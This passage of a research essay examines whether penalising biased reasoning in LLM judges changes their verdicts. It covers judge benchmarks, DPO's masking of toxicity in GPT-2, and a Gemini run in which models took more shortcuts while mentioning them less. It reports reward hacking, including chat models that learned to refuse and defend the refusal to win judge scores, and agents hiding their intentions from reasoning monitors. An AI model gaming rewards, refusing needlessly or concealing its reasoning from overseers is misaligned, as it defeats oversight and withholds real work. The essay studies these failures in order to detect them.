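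Other comparisons give little reason to think judge training makes a model generally robust. In *JudgePanel* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no judge training, scored 57.7% on JudgeBench and 65.7% on RM-Bench. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a much larger judge trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, scored 56.5% and 69.2%. Most of the specialised judges in that study favoured answers in one position. But style bias isn't inevitable. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the best evaluator got 90.1% of RM-Bench's hard pairs right, while two others got 34.2% and 41.3%.

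### When another model searches for the surface

A benchmark tests a judge on the few surface changes its designers chose. Supplying the reward for training another model is a much harder test, because that model tries thousands of answers and learns to write whatever scores well. It will find weaknesses in the judge that nobody thought to look for.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran this test with a "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, standing in for the truth. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match the scores. Non-reasoning judges learned by SFT to give a score directly. Reasoning judges first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then trained with GRPO on the reward

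$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the gold judge's. The researchers then used each judge to train three chat models for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the results.

All the chat models learned to earn nearly the maximum reward from the judge that trained them, but the gold judge's ratings of them depended on how the training judge had itself been trained. In the table, agreement is 100 if two judges always match and 0 if they match no more often than chance.

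| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for the chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how judges performed under pressure. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while the one with the lowest appeared to succeed.

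The apparent success also turned out to be a failure. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of the chat models and found that it consistently declined the request and surrounded the refusal with arguments that this was the right response. It had learned to get high scores from the judge without giving better answers. Adding a warning about this pattern to the gold judge's instructions didn't solve the problem.

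The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The Qwen team used the same benchmark to show that judges that give better reasons train better chat models, so people should read those models' answers before relying on the gains.

The penalty contributed very little in this experiment. GRPO penalises inaccurate scores, but judges trained with GRPO alone failed in much the same way as the non-reasoning judges. After distillation, GRPO mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. The difference came from imitating the gold judge's reasoning. This may also have passed on the gold judge's blind spots, which would explain why a trick that fooled the trained judge fooled the gold judge too.

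### Consistency with the judge's own opinions

Another way to change the surroundings and keep the substance is to ask about one rule at a time, then about all the rules together. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), six judges assessed 500 AI responses against 57 rules based on OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each verdict was 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. Breaking any rule breaks the whole set, so a consistent judge should satisfy

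$$Y_{\text{all}} = \max_i \, Y_i$$

where Y_i is its verdict on rule i alone and Y_all is its verdict on the whole set. If a judge finds that a response breaks rule 12 but then approves it under all 57 rules, it is inconsistent.

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of responses with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. They were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full set. In one case, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when it read the same rule among the others.

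Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, with GRPO. The reward for a verdict on the full set of rules was the estimated probability that it matched the verdict implied by the original model's answers about single rules. On held-out responses, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training changed 36.4% of the judge's full-set verdicts but only 3.7% of its single-rule judgments. Its reasoning about the full set grew from 1,600 to 2,200 tokens on average, and it examined each rule in more depth.

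The judge had learned to make better use of judgments it could already make. Its training included no labels showing which responses broke the rules, so it had no new standard to learn from. If the original model misunderstood rule 12, the reward would have trained it to repeat that mistake more reliably. The researchers point out that training the single-rule judgments to match the whole-set verdicts would have been equally valid. That would also have made the judge more consistent, by making it more lenient.

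Training for consistency could make some verdicts worse. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time when it sees a rule alone, and that these mistakes are independent. Checking 57 rules one at a time, it would report at least one violation in 68% of responses that break none of them. Training its verdict on the whole set to agree with these single-rule verdicts would teach it to wrongly fail those responses.

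GRPO penalised verdicts that conflicted with the judge's own opinions, so the training included negative examples. But the study didn't compare this with rewarding consistent verdicts alone. Rewriting the rules also helped, without any training. Two rewritten sets, both stating which rules took priority, made 17.8% and 21.4% of the responses consistent and about 4% inconsistent.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, without changing the judges' parameters. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons, though on only 66.0% of those about whether the final answer was correct. Reweighting the qualities with a simple formula raised average agreement with reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Verdicts can therefore become more accurate when a judge learns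 how much each quality counts toward the labels, even if it gets no better at assessing those qualities. The gain was 4.0 points without RM-Bench, where several judges became almost perfect because clear style differences in the sampled pairs made the labels easy to predict.

### Separating the penalty from the rest of the training

*FairJudge* uses negative examples that target surface features. It first trains the judge with SFT on rules and sample judgments. It then uses DPO to favour judgments that ignore changes in order, length or format over judgments swayed by them. Finally, it uses GRPO to make the judge's comparisons agree with its scores for single answers. It also trains versions that each leave out one stage. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels on three tests.

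| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Without SFT | 74.1 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
| Without DPO | 75.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| Without GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| All three stages | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

The DPO stage, which penalises biased judgments, added just over one point on the first two tests. It added 3.4 points on the third, which comes from the same data pipeline as the training examples. SFT and GRPO each added more than DPO on the first two tests. These figures measure agreement with labels, not how often the judge still changes its verdict when only the order or length changes. The judge may also have learned to recognise the style of the stronger model that wrote the preferred judgments.

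Zhou and colleagues put the misleading surface features in the answers instead. They generated worse answers with planted biases, then used reinforcement learning to train judges on the resulting pairs. They report less bias and little loss of general ability. Judges can't rely on surface features to pick the better answer in these pairs, much as with RM-Bench's hard pairs, and the method doesn't require anyone to write a biased judgment.

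Reinforcement learning can also improve a judge much more than imitation does. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with a larger gold judge on 60.0% of story comparisons before training. Agreement was 60.7% after STaR, a method that imitates a model's own successful reasoning, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO. GRPO rewards right verdicts and penalises wrong ones, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the penalty. Liu and colleagues' results show that a judge with high agreement on fixed answers may still not hold up when another model trains against it.

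*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) comes closer to isolating the training signal. A generator solves a mathematics problem, and a verifier accepts the solution or explains what is wrong. If the verifier rejects it, the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. An untrained verifier gave the solutions higher scores from round to round, but their accuracy stayed flat.

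The researchers kept the generator fixed and changed only how the verifier learned. Reinforcement learning on verdicts, which penalises wrong ones, helped only slightly. SFT on feedback from a copy of the model that could see a reference solution didn't help. Their own method was self-distillation, which Hong and colleagues also used for judges. The verifier writes its own feedback and learns from the informed copy's predictions. Combining this with reinforcement learning on verdicts roughly doubled the generator's final accuracy compared with using an untrained verifier, to 27.4% on hard problems and 5.5% on problems the generator had not solved in 32 earlier attempts.

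Better verdicts explain only part of this gain. When Wu and Raghunathan gave the generator true verdicts in every condition, accuracy on hard problems was 5.2 points higher with the untrained verifier's feedback than with a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong. The trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points. The informed copy can show the verifier where the mistake is, unlike a penalty on a wrong verdict.

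## Is the penalised pattern erased or only kept out of the text?

A judge may stop writing that it likes an answer's layout and still choose by layout. Suppose training penalises "its first step is tidy, so the better answer is B" until the judge stops writing it. The penalty may have removed a particular word, the tendency to give layout as a reason, or the computation that lets layout affect the verdict. The table shows how each change would look in the pencil problem, where answer B has the numbered steps and the wrong multiplication.

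| What the penalty removed | What the judge now writes | Verdict if the numbered steps move to answer A |
|---|---|---|
| The word "tidy" | "Its first step is neat, so the better answer is B" | Changes to A |
| The tendency to give layout as a reason | "B is more complete, so the better answer is B" | Changes to A |
| The use of layout in reaching the verdict | "B's first step is wrong, so the better answer is A" | Stays at A |

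Someone who reads only the rationales would notice that "neat" has replaced "tidy", but might well take "more complete" for an improvement. A rationale that mentions layout also doesn't prove that the evaluator chose by layout, since the right judgment in the pencil problem begins by praising B's clear steps too.

DPO and GRPO work on the probabilities of written tokens, so any change to the network that makes the penalised judgment less likely satisfies either training objective. Researchers have to look inside the network or test its verdicts to find out which change occurred.

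### Toxic language after DPO

The best-known study of this kind is about toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a small language model with 24 layers. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, which together add the following to the model's internal state x:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here k_i is a neuron's key vector, v_i is its value vector, and g is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. A neuron fires when x points in a similar direction to its key vector. It then adds its value vector to the state, which makes some words more likely.

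The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, then picked out the 128 value vectors closest to the direction the classifier had learned. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the model's last-layer state cut the average toxicity score of its writing from 0.453 to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. But no part of the network had changed much, including the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the input to the toxic neurons, so they fired less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the old capability without removing it.

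To confirm this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original 0.453, and the model's general language quality did not suffer. Suppose that x · k was 0.5 for one neuron before training and 0.05 afterwards. Multiplying k by ten brings it back to 0.5. The edit can't turn a negative match into a positive one, so it probably worked on text where the neurons still fired weakly. Such a large edit might also have made the original model more toxic, so the close match between the scores may be partly luck.

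In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, dispute the role of the toxic neurons. They took four models from before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activity after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the main mechanism, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

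The rest of the effect came from small shifts across nearly all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxicity into the original models, toxicity fell more than under DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

The two papers disagree about where the change happened, but both found that the old value vectors survived almost intact. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". Both papers suggest that the vectors survived because DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model favours many small changes over a few large ones. Undoing the training doesn't require knowledge of neurons, either. Lee and colleagues point to studies in which as few as 100 fine-tuning examples removed a model's safety training.

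### Keeping a capability and using it

A chat model that can still write insults after training is a problem because someone may bring the behaviour back. A sound judge, however, has to recognise layout in order to disregard it, so finding a representation of layout inside a trained judge would prove very little. We need to know whether that representation still affects the verdict.

*MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO's effect on the hidden embedding h as roughly the addition of one fixed direction d:

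$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d$$

Con-J's gains after DPO seem too large to be the direct effect of a fixed shift from some words towards others. Such a shift could hardly teach judgment. A fixed shift from "tidy" towards "wrong" would make the judge more likely to call a first step wrong whether or not it was. At the verdict, a fixed shift towards "A" would help when A is the better answer and do equal harm when B is, so it could only correct a habit of favouring one position. Some of the change must have depended on the answers, or the shift must have produced different rationales that led to different verdicts.

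*The Value Axis* (2026) tests whether training on words also changes how a model rates them internally. It measures this rating along a direction in the model's internal state that is meant to encode whether the model is on the right track. After DPO in favour of a chosen word, the share of cases in which that word ranked highest along this direction rose by 15 points on average, and it rose in 44 of 50 models. Training ten models to avoid a word had a smaller effect, raising the share of cases in which the word ranked lowest from 21.9% to 27.3%. So the penalty changed the internal rating as well as the output, but only slightly. It is unclear whether the internal rating affects the model's choices, because artificially raising an option's rating did not make the model choose it more often.

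### Biases that never reach the rationale

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for biases inside judges. They gave the judges pairs of inputs with the same facts but different framing. For example, one version included a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, by default without writing any reasons.

For each type of bias, the framing moved the judge's internal state in a consistent direction. When the researchers added this direction to the state for a neutral input, the judge scored the input as if it contained the framing. Subtracting the direction from the state for a biased input restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The bias was therefore in the computation that produced the score, and there was no written reason for a penalty to act on.

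Xu and colleagues note that pushing along this direction can change scores, but that this doesn't prove the judge normally uses it. The distinction matters in practice. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) located internal pathways for position and length bias that researchers can switch off, but a common method for finding the responsible components identified the wrong ones. Neither study compares a judge before and after training on negative examples, which would be a natural next step.

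Judges also leave their biases out when they do write reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as written by an expert, an ordinary person or a language model, or as old or new. The labels changed verdicts, but the rationales often didn't mention them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that closed models such as Claude and Gemini mentioned such cues less often than open ones but were no less biased.

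A penalty on stated reasons misses judgments where the evaluator doesn't state its real reason. If an evaluator bases 100 judgments on layout but mentions layout in 20, the penalty applies to only those 20. The other 80 may look sound, and training will use some of them as positive examples.

### A penalty that fell on the reasoning by accident

An accident at Google provides some of the clearest evidence that a penalty can change the text without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the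 run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start the figures would be:

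| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, much less than its use of suspicious words did. The model may have discussed each shortcut more briefly, or stopped discussing shortcuts it considered and rejected. A developer who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen the count fall sharply while the problem got worse.

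In a comparable run, Google shielded the reasoning from the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. The evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts is weaker, because shortcuts often become more common during reinforcement learning anyway. Google cites the run where mentions declined as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

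The result shows that a model can separate what it writes from what it does when training rewards this. Training rewards a judge for doing so only if the style of an answer helps to predict the label. Suppose that answers with numbered steps are better in 70% of the training pairs, so picking the numbered answer beats guessing. If the developer also penalises rationales for mentioning layout, the judge's best strategy on those questions is to follow layout without mentioning it. If numbered answers are better in only half of the pairs, following layout is no better than guessing, and training does not reward the judge for continuing to do it.

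Most judges train on outcome labels, which don't single out mentions of style. Google's run is closer to training with a reward that targets the reasons themselves, like the one under which one-sided praise almost disappeared from the Qwen team's judges. It was also a single small run that did not contribute to any released model. The effect might be stronger in judges like Con-J and SFR-Judge, which depend so little on their rationales that leaving out their real reasons would hardly affect their performance.

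A model's written reasoning can stop matching its behaviour even when no penalty targets shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study of open models, added a common term that penalises drifting from the original model. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One possible explanation is that the penalty applies to every token. Reasoning takes up many tokens and the shortcut itself may take few, so keeping the reasoning conventional reduces the penalty more than giving up the shortcut would. GRPO usually includes the same kind of term.

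### When changing the text changes the verdict

A judge reads its own rationale before giving a verdict, so changing the rationale can change the verdict. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported a case where penalising bad reasoning helped. The researchers used a second model to check an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating and included its findings in the reward. Light training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but after too much training they hid their intentions and kept cheating.

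Con-J also fits this view, since writing rationales made it rely much less on a misleading length cue.

The more the verdict varies with the rationale, the more the penalty changes decisions. Suppose a judge gives style as its reason in 60% of its judgments on problems like the pencil one, and checks the arithmetic in the other 40%. It picks the neater answer 90% of the time after giving a style-based reason, and always picks the right answer after a check. When the wrong answer is the neater one, the judge picks it 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time.

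A penalty now cuts style-based reasons from 60% to 5%. Three outcomes are possible:

- If arithmetic checks take their place and the verdict follows from what the judge writes, it picks the neat wrong answer only 4.5% of the time.
- If the judge forms its preference before it writes and then finds a reason to match, it still picks the neat wrong answer 54% of the time.
- If the lost probability goes to vague reasons such as "B is more complete", the figure may also stay at 54%, even if the verdict does follow from the text.

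We can't tell from the original judge's outputs which of these to expect, because style-based reasons would appear alongside verdicts for the neater answer whether the reasons led to the verdicts or an early preference led to both.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

The test is to penalise style-based reasons, then edit only the style of the answers and count the verdicts that change.

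The training pairs should come from the judge's own samples. Both judgments in a pair should reach the same correct verdict, but only the rejected one should give layout, length or tone as its reason. No pair contrasts a right verdict with a wrong one, so any change in the verdicts must come from the penalty on the reasons. A second copy of the judge should train on the same number of pairs that penalise a harmless habit, such as restating the question. This controls for the general effects of a penalty, which can be large. Welleck and colleagues, for example, reduced repetition by penalising words at random.

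For the test, the experimenter takes new problems with one right and one wrong answer and moves the numbered steps from one answer to the other. A program can do this without touching the numbers. Rewriting the tone or length takes more care, and people should check that the content has stayed the same, as Xu and colleagues did for their rewritten answers. The judge sees every version in both orders, and sees some unedited pairs twice to show how often its verdict changes by chance. A measure that cancels most of this noise is

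$$S = P(\text{picks A} \mid \text{A has the steps}) - P(\text{picks A} \mid \text{B has the steps})$$

S is 0 for a judge that ignores layout and 1 for a judge that always follows it. In the example above, S is 0.48 before training. The table shows what the experimenter might find after it.

| | Rationales that cite style | S |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.48 |
| After training, if only the text changed | 5% | 0.48 |
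| After training, if the decision changed too | 5% | 0.04 |

With 1,000 problems, the standard error of S would be about 0.02, so even a partial change would be easy to detect. The experimenter should move the arithmetic slip from one answer to the other, because a judge that always picks the first answer would also score zero on S.

If S stays high, people can judge how far the suppression went by checking the rationales for style-based reasons in new words, such as "easy to follow" in place of "tidy". If those have gone too, the judge has lost the tendency to give style as a reason but still chooses by style.

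Even if S falls, the judge may have kept its preference for layout and learned to bypass it. To test this, the experimenter could fine-tune the judge on 100 ordinary judgments unrelated to style and measure S again. A quick return towards 0.48 would mean the preference had survived, as toxicity did in GPT-2 medium. The experimenter could also use Xu and colleagues' method to find the internal direction for layout before training, then add it to the judge's state after training. If adding it no longer changes the verdict, the penalty has probably broken the link between layout and choice. But the judge could instead have learned to represent layout in a different direction, so the experimenter should search for the direction again in the trained judge.

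The whole experiment should be run twice, with added rewards for correct verdicts. The neater answer would be right half the time in one run and 70% of the time in the other. If Google's result applies to judges, they should stop citing style in their rationales in both runs, but S should stay high only in the 70% run.
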